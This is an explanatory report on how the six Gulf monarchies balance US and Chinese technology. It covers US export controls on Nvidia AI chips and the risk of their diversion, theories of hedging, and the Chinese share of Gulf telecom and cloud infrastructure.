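# Gulf States Between US and Chinese Technology, and the Risk of Chip Diversion

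## Which states, companies and rules are involved?

The Gulf states are the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a regional bloc: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. They depend on the United States for much of their defence and on China for much of their trade. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also want to become major sites for artificial intelligence (AI) data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. To do so, they need advanced processors designed by American companies. The US government restricts exports of these processors, chiefly to keep them from China's military. Both countries also buy technology from Chinese companies, so US officials worry that the processors, or the computing power they provide, could end up serving China.

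### The six states

Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest US air base in the region, which housed about 10,000 personnel in 2025. Kuwait has the US Army's main supply base in the area, and Oman lets US forces use its ports and airfields under an agreement dating from 1980. President Donald Trump announced in November 2025 that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally, a legal status that eases arms sales and military cooperation but does not commit the US to defend the country. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, says the UAE has been a "Major Defense Partner" since September 2024 and is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East.

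China's customs administration recorded about $288 billion of trade with the six states in 2024. Saudi Arabia accounted for about $107 billion, the UAE for about $102 billion, and the other four together for about $80 billion. China's imports from the six are mostly oil and gas, and its exports to them are mostly manufactured goods.

### The companies

Nvidia is the American company that designs the processors most Gulf AI plans depend on. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) calls this a "huge bet". Huawei is a Chinese maker of telecom equipment that also sells cloud services and its own AI chips, called Ascend.

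G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI group that Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) describes as state-run. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. G42's subsidiary Core42 runs cloud and computing services. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has become one of the Emirati side's public voices on chip security, for example in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). MGX is a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm. It is politically awkward in Washington because it invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company with ties to the Trump family, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

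Humain is the Saudi counterpart to G42. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, set it up in 2025 and owns it. In October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, 50 of them for an American customer whose name it did not give, as reported in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw.)

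### What a controlled chip does

A controlled chip is an AI processor powerful enough to need a US licence for some destinations or buyers. It mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, and it is valuable because it can do many of these multiplications at once. Training a model means running this arithmetic over enormous amounts of data while adjusting the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. Answering a user's question takes the same kind of arithmetic but leaves the parameters unchanged. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so companies wire thousands together.

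The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, set the current limits in October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) says that a chip is controlled if it exceeds either of two limits. The first is on total performance, which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can do about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The second is on performance density, which is that score divided by the area of the chip. BIS added the second limit because buyers could otherwise avoid the first by using a larger number of smaller chips, which would match the restricted ones once combined, as *Semiconductor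 and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023) explains.

BIS says it controls these chips because models that run on them can speed up military planning, logistics and battlefield decisions, and can help with radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also cites facial-recognition surveillance. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but US law still applies to them because the US claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that depend on its technology.

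A company can use a chip without owning it. Cloud providers fill data centres with processors and rent them out by the hour. The customer uploads data and software over the internet and downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. A customer in Shanghai can therefore use chips in Abu Dhabi, with only data crossing a border.

The export control system was built around shipments of hardware and was poorly suited to this remote access. BIS asked for public comment on the risks of rented computing in 2023, but a rule aimed directly at it did not take effect until 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for controlled chips if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under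 a US arms embargo.

### How an export licence works

When a manufacturer sends servers full of Nvidia chips to a data centre in Riyadh, the manufacturer is the exporter. The company that takes final delivery in Saudi Arabia is the ultimate consignee, and whoever uses the servers is the end user. The ultimate consignee and the end user can be the same company. A separate purchaser may pay for the servers, and an intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, may handle them on the way.

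The exporter first determines which category of the US control list covers the servers, then checks whether that category needs a licence for Saudi Arabia and whether any party to the deal is itself under restrictions. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies to BIS and states who will receive the goods and for what purpose. BIS consults other departments, including State and Defense. For each kind of case, the regulations set a starting position, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a review on the merits.

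A licence usually comes with conditions, which can cap the number of chips, require guards and cybersecurity measures, limit who may use the machines, or oblige the recipient to report to BIS. After delivery, sending the servers to another country counts as a re-export, and handing them to a different user inside Saudi Arabia counts as an in-country transfer. Either may need new permission. Diversion means that a chip goes to a user or use that the permission does not allow.

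US export rules sort countries into groups by the risk US officials see in them. Group A:5 holds close partners, which qualify for many exemptions. The D groups hold countries of concern, numbered by reason: D:1 for national security in general, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for a US arms embargo. China is in D:5. When the controls on AI chips reached the Gulf, they relied on the older D:4 missile classification, which then included all six Gulf states.

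The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send specified US items without a licence, wherever the organisation is located. Huawei has been on it since 2019. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) added thirteen Chinese entities, made up of two chip developers and their subsidiaries, and from then on a chip factory needed a licence to deliver to them. An exporter has to check both the Entity List and D:5, since an address in a friendly country can belong to a listed company. D:5 also applies to some companies outside the countries it covers. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai, for example, needs a licence for controlled chips just as its parent does.

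### The rules for the Gulf since 2023

- August 2023: Nvidia discloses a new US licence requirement for A100 and H100 chips going to some Middle Eastern countries.
- 17 October 2023: BIS announces licence requirements for controlled chips to all six Gulf states, effective a month later.
- 15 January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports.
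- 13 May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
- 15 May 2025: The United States and the UAE unveil a joint AI framework and a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.
- 19 November 2025: The Commerce Department approves up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain.
- 10 July 2026: BIS lets the UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight US companies receive controlled chips in the UAE without a licence.

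Nvidia mentioned the first of these steps in a quarterly filing, but Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries* noted that the filing left unclear which countries were affected. The October rule made this clear, and the list of destinations that Mondaq published includes all six Gulf states. BIS said it acted because of reports that countries of concern were obtaining restricted items through third countries.

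Sources disagree about how restrictive the 2023 rule was. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), set a presumption of approval for destinations outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, provided the buyer had no headquarters or parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. Yet Cinzia Bianco and Herman Quarles van Ufford of the European Council on Foreign Relations, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Trump's AI thaw*, write that the rule effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE and halted or delayed flagship projects. Both accounts can be right, because officials can be slow to decide even when approval is presumed, and a slow decision disrupts a data centre waiting for processors almost as much as a refusal.

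The Diffusion Rule would have gone much further. It sorted the world into three tiers, according to *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom were exempt, while China, Russia and Iran faced the strictest controls. Some 150 countries in between, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Israel, India and Switzerland, faced limits on how many chips they could import. Gulf governments were furious. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew the rule two days earlier. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and relegated dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. It also warned companies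 about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips.

BIS promised a replacement but never wrote one. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The 2023 requirements therefore continued to apply in practice to the Gulf, and the November 2026 rule on remote access formally restored them. They still cover Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, while the UAE alone has its own terms.

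The May 2025 framework was a political agreement and did not itself release any chips. Under it, G42 would build the campus over ten square miles, starting with one gigawatt, and American companies would operate the data centres. In the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE commits to stringent measures against diversion, and the two governments undertake to tighten customer checks and reserve the computing power for US hyperscalers (very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other approved cloud providers. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) names OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as G42's partners and gives a first target of 200 megawatts in 2026.

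Six months later, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy chips themselves. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* measures the allowance in GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips, and makes it conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that it does not list. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman urged the department to publish these requirements. He also wrote that one gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts and the full Abu Dhabi campus would need about 2.5 million chips, so the November approvals mattered more for the precedent they set than for the number of chips they allowed.

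### The central question

Huawei and other Chinese firms were important suppliers to G42 until the US government forced the company to give up its Chinese hardware as a condition of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024, according to CFR. None of the published rules above requires the same of a whole country. They apply to particular chips and companies, so a government can host an American data centre and still buy Chinese network equipment.

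Whether that is safe depends partly on how close Chinese equipment and customers come to the American chips, how good the checks are, and what Gulf governments would do if Washington refused. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley wrote in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024) that too little protection puts American technology at risk, while too much may drive buyers to America's rivals. There is some evidence for the second danger. Bianco and Quarles van Ufford report that after the 2023 restrictions, Chinese companies moved in with AI platforms that had few or no limits on their use, although Gulf policymakers had preferred American ones.

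## What is hedging, and does it describe Gulf technology policy?

Hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers so that pressure or withdrawal by either one would not be ruinous. Scholars of international relations took the word from finance, where investors hedge by spreading their money to limit the damage from any one loss. *Choosing not to choose* (Figiaconi, 2025) dates the term's wide use to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when small and medium-sized states in Southeast Asia were trying to stay on good terms with both the United States and a rising China. Think tanks and newspapers now apply it to the Gulf. Whether it fits depends on which of several scholarly definitions is used and on the technology, since a Gulf state can buy its chips from one side and its telecom network from the other.

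### Hedging and its alternatives

Before the term "hedging" came into use, international relations scholars mainly described weaker states as balancing or bandwagoning when great powers compete. A state balances when it arms itself or allies with others against the power that threatens it. It bandwagons when it joins the threatening power. Later writers added bandwagoning for profit, in which a state joins the stronger side for the expected gains. A neutral state takes neither side.

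Evelyn Goh, a specialist in Southeast Asian security, defined hedging as what states do when they "cannot decide upon more straightforward alternatives" such as these. They cultivate a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. According to Jürgen Haacke's summary in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, she thought Southeast Asian governments in the mid-2000s hedged by engaging closely with China, helping the United States stay in the region as a counterweight, and trying to tie all the large powers into regional relationships.

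Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian political scientist, treats hedging as a kind of insurance. In The Asan Forum's *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia*, he gives three signs of it: the government avoids taking sides, it both pleases and displeases the same great power, and it diversifies to keep its options open. He considers the hedging heavier when more of this behavior is visible. Among the signs that a state is instead balancing against China, Kuik includes helping the United States with "technological decoupling", the separation of Chinese and Western supply chains. This is one of the few places where the general theory touches on buying technology.

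Kuik and Figiaconi disagree about whether hedging states are neutral. Kuik thinks a hedger is too active to be neutral, because it builds partnerships with as many powers as it can. Figiaconi thinks hedging is a form of neutrality, because the hedger avoids clear alignment and keeps a balanced position between the rivals. If Figiaconi is right, Qatar and Bahrain can hardly be hedgers, because they host American bases.

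### Haacke's objection

Haacke compared studies of Southeast Asia and found that scholars disagreed about which states were hedging. Kuik classed most of the region as hedging and called Vietnam a "heavy hedger". Darren Lim and Zack Cooper excluded Vietnam and counted only Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei. Another pair of authors counted only Malaysia, Singapore, Laos and Thailand. Singapore was the only state that scholars consistently counted.

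Haacke blames Kuik's definition, which covers every mixture between pure balancing and pure bandwagoning. Most countries want both security and profit from the great powers, so it is hard to see which would fall outside it. The abstract of Kuik's new book, in Columbia SIPA's *Theorizing Hedging* (2026), still calls hedging the "modal behavior" of states that are not great powers. Kuik treats this as a finding about how states behave, but Haacke would attribute it to a loose concept. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) describe the meaning of the term as deeply contested.

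Haacke's remedy is to separate risks from threats. A threat comes from an actor that has both the means and the intent to do harm. A risk is something that might go wrong, with some probability and some degree of harm. States balance or bandwagon in response to threats, and they hedge to reduce risks. To identify a hedger, he looks at how leaders describe the danger, whether their military preparations are limited, and whether they leave it unclear which side they would join if the danger became real.

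Haacke concludes that diversification alone does not prove hedging, because a government may add partners for many other reasons. He also concludes that a government is not hedging if it works hard to make one great power its main fallback. Most Gulf states do this in defence. However, Haacke notes an older strand of research that uses the word for supply risks such as an interruption of oil imports, where a buyer gives up some profit to limit the damage. Chips fit that usage well, and evidence can show whether Gulf governments are hedging in this sense by paying for a second source of computing that they would not otherwise want.

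### Applying the theory to the Gulf

Much of the early work on Gulf hedging was about Iran. Yoel Guzansky, an Israeli political scientist, examined the five smaller Gulf states in 2015 and found that most of them hedged by cooperating with Iran while relying on outside protection against it. Oman and Qatar went furthest. Oman held joint exercises with Iran while giving American forces access to its bases. The exception was Bahrain, whose policy Guzansky classed as balancing against Iran or bandwagoning with Saudi Arabia. American protection made hedging easier, since the United States did much of the work of deterring Iran.

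A state can also stop hedging, as the UAE's history shows. For decades, Dubai re-exported goods to Iran while the federation bought American and French weapons. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, Abu Dhabi moved towards open balancing, strengthening its forces and its ties to Washington and Riyadh.

Guzansky adds two points that also apply to the US–China rivalry. He argues that states hedge mainly for security, not only to win concessions from allies by avoiding taking sides. He also warns that a dominant ally may lose patience and demand that the weaker state prove its loyalty through a sacrifice. Washington made such a demand when it required G42 to give up its Chinese hardware.

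In *Strategic Hedging in the Arab Peninsula*, Jean-Loup Samaan argues that Gulf rulers diversified towards Asian partners because they feared an American retreat, and that they did so separately, without a common Gulf policy. If he is right, each of the six Gulf states should have its own technology policy to explain.

Theories of hedging usually treat the state as a single actor. *Explaining Third World Alignment* (David, 1991) focuses instead on the ruler. It argues that leaders in developing countries choose partners to counter foreign and domestic threats to their own rule, which it calls omnibalancing. *War, Vulnerability & Omnibalancing* (Al-Jufairi, 2026) applies this theory to the Gulf monarchies, where power is highly centralised and a foreign alliance can affect the government's standing at home. For example, American bases deter Iran but also give it targets, which may turn the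 public against hosting them.

None of these theorists set out to explain purchases of AI chips. The predictions below are inferences from their definitions.

| Theory | What a Gulf government would buy | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing against China | American or allied technology throughout, even at a higher price | New Chinese networks or AI models in government use |
| Bandwagoning with the US for profit | American technology wherever Washington offers enough in return | Chinese suppliers that stay after Washington makes a generous offer to replace them |
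| Neutrality | Technology from both sides on similar terms | A promise to one power to keep the other out |
| Hedging | A second supplier that can do the first one's job, even at extra cost | Two suppliers that do different jobs, with no usable fallback |
| Omnibalancing | Whatever best protects the rulers at home and abroad | Rulers who give up useful tools of domestic control for little gain in protection |

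Omnibalancing is the hardest of the five to refute because almost any purchase can fit it. A surveillance network helps a ruler watch opponents, a data centre may create jobs, and a deal with Washington helps secure protection. Omnibalancing is more useful for explaining why a government wants a technology than for predicting where the government will buy it.

### When a second supplier pays: an illustration

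Suppose a Gulf government gets all its advanced chips from American companies and is considering a second supplier. Let *p* be the chance that the American companies cut it off, and *L* its loss if it then has no alternative. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the second supplier, *q* the added chance that the US government punishes it for doing so, and *S* the loss from that punishment. The numbers used in this example are invented.

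Without a second supplier, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the government avoids that loss but pays *c* and faces an expected punishment of *qS*. Hedging therefore pays when:

*pL* > *c* + *qS*

If *p* = 0.1, *L* = 100, *c* = 3, *q* = 0.05 and *S* = 80, the left side is 10 and the right side is 3 + 4 = 7, so the second supplier is worth having. It is no longer worth having once *q* rises above 0.0875. At *q* = 0.1, for example, the right side is 3 + 8 = 11. Washington can therefore end a hedge by making punishment slightly more likely, or by becoming a more reliable supplier. With *q* still at 0.05, hedging is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls below 0.07.

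The formula assumes that the second supplier can fully replace the first. If it could cover only 60% of the loss, the benefit would fall from 10 to 6, and hedging would not be worthwhile even at the lower risk of punishment. The formula also treats cut-off and punishment as separate events, but Washington's most obvious punishment for buying Chinese chips would be to withhold American ones. If it did so, hedging would make a cut-off more likely.

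The formula leaves out a possible gain, since a credible Chinese alternative may persuade Washington to offer better terms. If this gain exceeds 1 in the second example, the purchase is worthwhile again, although by Guzansky's standard it is then a bargaining tactic as much as a hedge.

In *When Hedging Fails*, Korolev (2025) argues that hedging harmed some smaller powers. He looks for the reasons in the uncertainty they faced, the protection available to them and the prudence of their leaders.

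### How Gulf officials describe their policy

Gulf officials do not usually talk about hedging. Prince Faisal bin Farhan, the Saudi foreign minister, said during Xi Jinping's visit to Riyadh in December 2022 that cooperation with China did not mean giving up cooperation with the United States. A year earlier Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser to the UAE's president, had said he feared that competition between the two powers would become a new cold war, which would hurt small states that could do little to prevent it. He also said the UAE had stopped work on a Chinese port facility because Washington was worried about it, although the Emiratis did not agree that the facility was military.

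In the May 2025 framework and since, the UAE has described its approach to chips as partnership. By Kuik's account, the absence of the word "hedging" is weak evidence that the UAE is not hedging. He calls hedging "a policy without pronouncement", since a government that announced it would attract the suspicion it was trying to avoid. What governments buy is better evidence of whether they are hedging than what they say.

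### Three readings of Gulf conduct

The most common view is that Gulf states are hedging. Al Majalla's 2025 article *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* calls this "technological hedging", which means combining American chips with low-cost Chinese AI models as protection against dependence on the United States. The description meets Kuik's loose tests, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE avoid choosing between the United States and China in general, satisfy Washington on some matters and disappoint it on others, and buy from both countries.

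By the stricter test in the table, hedging does not describe Gulf policy on chips. The two countries' largest announced computing projects depend on Nvidia processors, and a Chinese AI model cannot replace these because it needs processors to run on. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, and Al Majalla reports that one already operates in the Dammam data centres of Aramco Digital, part of the Saudi state oil group. A ministry that used such a model on American chips would be protected if an American AI company withdrew its service, but not if BIS refused the next chip licence. The best evidence of a hedge in chips would be a large, working set of Huawei Ascend processors that a Gulf government maintained despite the extra cost and Washington's displeasure.

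A second reading is that Gulf states divide their technology by layer, with American chips at the top, Chinese equipment in telecom networks, and both Chinese and American models. This division has an economic basis. In 2023 the six states' goods trade with China was more than three and a half times their goods trade with the United States, according to figures in Al-Jufairi's *Gulf Foreign Policy Amid Escalation & Alliances* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that these ties and China's increasingly sophisticated exports make Gulf states less willing to side with the United States outside core security matters such as arms purchases.

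The inequality also suggests that a hedger would divide its suppliers by layer, because the risk of punishment differs from one product to another. Downloading a Chinese model costs little, and so far no published US rule makes a whole country give up Chinese models in return for American chips. Putting Chinese hardware in a data centre full of Nvidia processors is far more provocative. A cautious hedger would therefore keep its Chinese suppliers where Washington objects least. A buyer with no strategy might do the same because Chinese products are cheap. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether Gulf governments pay extra to keep the Chinese option, and Al Majalla gives low prices as one of the main reasons Chinese models appeal.

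The layers may also be hard to keep apart. According to a September 2026 commentary in The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, Gulf states could once keep their security ties with the United States fairly separate from their trade with China, but chips, cloud services, telecom networks and data now involve both security and trade. The commentary predicts that American pressure will come as technical conditions, such as cybersecurity standards or limits on certain platforms, and notes that a country cannot quickly replace a communications network after years of investment.

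On the third reading, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have already chosen the United States for advanced AI and are using Chinese models to negotiate the terms. Joint investments with American companies support this reading. Al Majalla lists a $10 billion AI hub that Google Cloud and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund planned to build together, and a $5 billion investment by Amazon and Humain. The same article says Chinese models give Gulf developers leverage over technology transfer, prices and American commitments.

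Third Way's 2023 paper *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf* warned that Gulf states might partly separate their technology from America's if they came to believe that Washington would deny them advanced chips in the long run. That year's restrictions tested this only partly, because Washington relented before anyone could conclude that the refusal was permanent. Chinese companies did move in with AI platforms, as the previous section noted, but G42 gave up Chinese hardware in 2024, and in 2025 both countries signed up for much larger American projects. They seemed to be waiting for a better offer from the United States, the supplier they preferred.

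Of the three explanations, division by layer best describes what Gulf states buy, and bargaining with Washington best explains why the chips are American. Hedging fairly describes their foreign policy as a whole, but it overstates how well they could cope if the chips stopped coming. The bargaining explanation would weaken if the UAE kept adding Chinese suppliers in areas where Washington had asked it to stop, even after winning licence-free access for its leading companies in July 2026.

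### Differences among the six

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran struck back at targets in the Gulf, strained every version of the policy. The commentary in The National concludes that no other outside power could match American air defence, intelligence and naval forces, and that the war did not undo the region's economic shift towards Asia. During the fighting Gulf governments also sought help from Asian partners, and Middle East Institute, NUS's *The Gulf’s China Conundrum* reports that they placed more weight on China than on India. UKM's *New Publication* summarises Kuik's recent book as arguing that whether a state hedges depends largely on how certain it is of its main threat and of its main ally's support, and that domestic politics then shapes the form hedging takes. The war made the threat from Iran clear, which ought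 to make hedging less attractive, but it also left Gulf governments less sure of American support, because American bases had drawn fire on their hosts.

Al-Jufairi finds that the six states respond very differently. Saudi Arabia is the most assertive of the three richer hedgers. It tolerates some friction with Washington and uses its other options to press for better terms, which he attributes partly to doubts about American reliability after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the 2019 attacks. The Saudi approach is close to the price reading. The UAE spreads its ties widely but adjusts quickly when the drawbacks grow. G42 fits that pattern, since it dropped its second supplier when *q* in the inequality rose.

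Qatar is more restrained. It has long-term gas contracts with China and was early to set up clearing for China's currency, but it buys few Chinese weapons and avoids joint defence ventures that could upset Washington. Al-Jufairi thinks that, of the three states, Qatar has the most confidence in American protection. If that carries over to technology, Qatar should be more willing than Saudi Arabia to accept American conditions on chips without first seeking a Chinese alternative.

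Oman has institutionalised neutrality. It has defence agreements with the United States and Britain, and it also cooperates with Iran on security. Al-Jufairi describes Kuwait as cautious and inclined to follow a Gulf consensus. In *Hedging as a Survival Strategy for Small States*, Mehmet Rakipoğlu argues that Kuwait has been more active, building up military cooperation with China and Turkey partly to guard against an American withdrawal and Saudi pressure.

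Bahrain is Al-Jufairi's "anti-hedging case" because it accepts dependence on Saudi Arabia and the United States in exchange for protection. If Bahrain relies on Chinese equipment for its networks even without hedging, then price and quality probably explain much of what the other five Gulf states buy too.

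## How much Gulf telecom and cloud infrastructure is Chinese?

Bahrain and the other five Gulf states all rely on Chinese network equipment. By early 2023, Huawei had contracts to build fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks in all six, according to *China and the Middle East* (2024), a chapter by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Chinese companies have a smaller presence in cloud computing, where American rivals have more sites and bigger budgets. Huawei has no confirmed sales of AI chips in the Gulf.

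### Radio equipment

A mobile network has a radio access network, a core and the links between them. The radio access network, usually the most expensive part, consists of the antennas on towers and the units that turn their signals into data. The core identifies subscribers, tracks each phone's location and passes traffic to the internet. Operators often split the radio network between suppliers by region, so a single operator may use both Huawei and Ericsson.

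Huawei was the largest seller of radio equipment in the Middle East and Africa in 2025, followed by Nokia and Ericsson. TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* reports this ranking, by the research firm Omdia, without regional percentages. TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* puts Huawei at 40% and ZTE, its smaller Chinese rival, at 14% of telecom equipment sales outside North America in the first half of 2025. Those figures include China, so they probably overstate the two companies' position in the Gulf. Gulf operators seldom publish contract values or the number of sites each supplier has, so outsiders cannot calculate national shares.

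Gulf operators were among the first in the world to deploy 5G, according to a 2019 Middle East Institute survey, and they chose their suppliers before Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei in 2020. By February 2020, 12 of Huawei's 91 5G contracts were in the Middle East, The National reported. Price was one attraction. El Kadi (2025), in *Local Agency Is Shaping China's Digital Footprint in the Gulf*, cites estimates that Chinese digital technology costs about 30% less than competing products, but the gap varies by type. Chinese state-backed banks also sometimes finance the projects.

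Analysys Mason's *Telecoms insights for the Middle East and North Africa* (2018) lists trials and first suppliers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and GlobalData's *Huawei Analyst Day 2019* (2019) names Huawei's main Gulf customers. Reuters reported in March 2019 that in Bahrain, VIVA had signed with Huawei and Batelco was working with Ericsson. SAMENA Council's telecom industry magazine, *SAMENA Trends* (2025), and Tanner's *Ericsson signs multi-year deal with stc to expand 5G network* cover more recent deals with European suppliers.

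| State | Chinese suppliers | European and American suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | stc: Huawei, from 2018 (Analysys Mason). Zain: Huawei (USCC). Mobily: 5G test agreement with Huawei, 2018 (Analysys Mason) | stc: Ericsson and Cisco from 2018, Nokia in 2025, larger Ericsson deal in September 2026. Zain: Nokia agreement in 2017 and new site in 2025. Mobily: Nokia test agreement in 2018, exploratory agreements with Ericsson in 2026 |
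| UAE | Etisalat (now e&): Huawei, during a 600-site roll-out in 2019 (GlobalData). du: Huawei (Middle East Institute) | Etisalat: Ericsson trial, 2017. du: Nokia trials, 2018 |
| Qatar | Vodafone Qatar: Huawei (Middle East Institute) | Ooredoo: Ericsson and Nokia |
| Kuwait | VIVA (now stc Kuwait): Huawei (USCC) | No switch announced |
| Bahrain | VIVA (now stc Bahrain): Huawei, February 2019 | Batelco: Ericsson |
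| Oman | Huawei 5G contract by early 2023 (USCC); the telecom regulator also has an agreement with Huawei (Gulf Business) | Ooredoo Oman: Nokia optical network, December 2024 (Telecom Review) |

The recent deals with Ericsson and Nokia add to Huawei's networks rather than replace them. In September 2026 stc, the largest Saudi operator, agreed to buy new sites and extra capacity from Ericsson over several years. Tanner notes that the work will cover "Ericsson's geographic footprint in Saudi Arabia", which implies that other suppliers keep the rest of the country.

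Nokia's contracts with stc and Zain are for Cloud RAN, in which software on ordinary servers does work that used to need special hardware at each tower. This is a step towards open designs because an operator can change the software without replacing the servers. A fully open network would also need standard connections between one company's radios and another's software, which Cloud RAN does not guarantee. Nokia is the only announced supplier in both Saudi projects. Zain's was the kingdom's first live Cloud RAN site, and the SAMENA Council reported later in 2025 that stc had launched its version commercially.

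Chinese suppliers were winning Saudi business in the same period. Telecom Review reported that ZTE signed an agreement with TAWAL, which owns Saudi mobile towers. Jin's *Huawei доверили организацию внутренних сетей в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) reports that Huawei then agreed to work with TAWAL on networks inside buildings.

### Core networks and subsea cables

The suppliers of network cores are harder to identify, because operators announce new towers to attract customers but have little reason to advertise the software that manages subscribers. A Huawei radio contract does not prove that the operator also bought a Huawei core. GlobalData ranked Huawei as a leader in two core products in 2019, one for mobile data and one for calls and messages. Core equipment is more sensitive than radio equipment because it holds information about every subscriber.

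Undersea cables carry most internet traffic between the Gulf and the rest of the world, and American and French companies have won some of the most important contracts to build them. The main Chinese builder is HMN Technologies, which belonged to Huawei until 2020. It competed to build SEA-ME-WE 6, a cable between Singapore and France, but the cable's owners, which include Mobily, chose the American company SubCom after lobbying by the US government. France's Alcatel Submarine Networks won the contract for 2Africa, a cable system with a planned branch to all six Gulf states.

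The equipment at a cable's landing station sends light through the fibre, and an operator can often buy it from a company other than the cable's builder. Even if a cable has no Chinese parts, its traffic may cross a Huawei network once it reaches land.

### Cloud regions

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a provider sells computing. Large regions contain several availability zones, each with its own power and network connections so that a failure in one does not stop the others. The number of regions is a poor measure of computing capacity, because one region may have many times more servers than another.

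Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in September 2023. It planned to invest $400 million in the region by 2028, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *Huawei and China's Cloud Giants Reportedly Gain Ground in Middle East* (2025). The region has three availability zones, according to a Huawei announcement on Zawya, while TrendForce counts four Huawei cloud facilities in Saudi Arabia. Both counts can be right, since a zone can occupy more than one building.

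Alibaba entered Saudi Arabia through a joint venture, the Saudi Cloud Computing Company. It also has a cloud region in the UAE. In October 2025 it opened a second data centre in Dubai, according to the Dubai Media Office. El Kadi reports that Alibaba has agreements in Oman to store cloud data.

Tencent Cloud says it launched two Saudi availability zones in 2025. In 2024 it supplied software for Mobily's business cloud, according to EqualOcean, which also reported that Tencent planned to spend more than $150 million in the Middle East over several years. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the $150 million as already invested. Tencent has since obtained a Saudi licence to serve government and financial customers, which gives it access to more sensitive data than an ordinary commercial cloud holds.

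ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the newest arrival. Its cloud business, BytePlus, is building its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East with Mobily in Riyadh, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The project will cost $120–150 million according to Ismail's *Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia* (2026), but more than $150 million according to the Saudi communications ministry's *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (MCIT, 2026). Some of that money is Mobily's, because the investment is joint.

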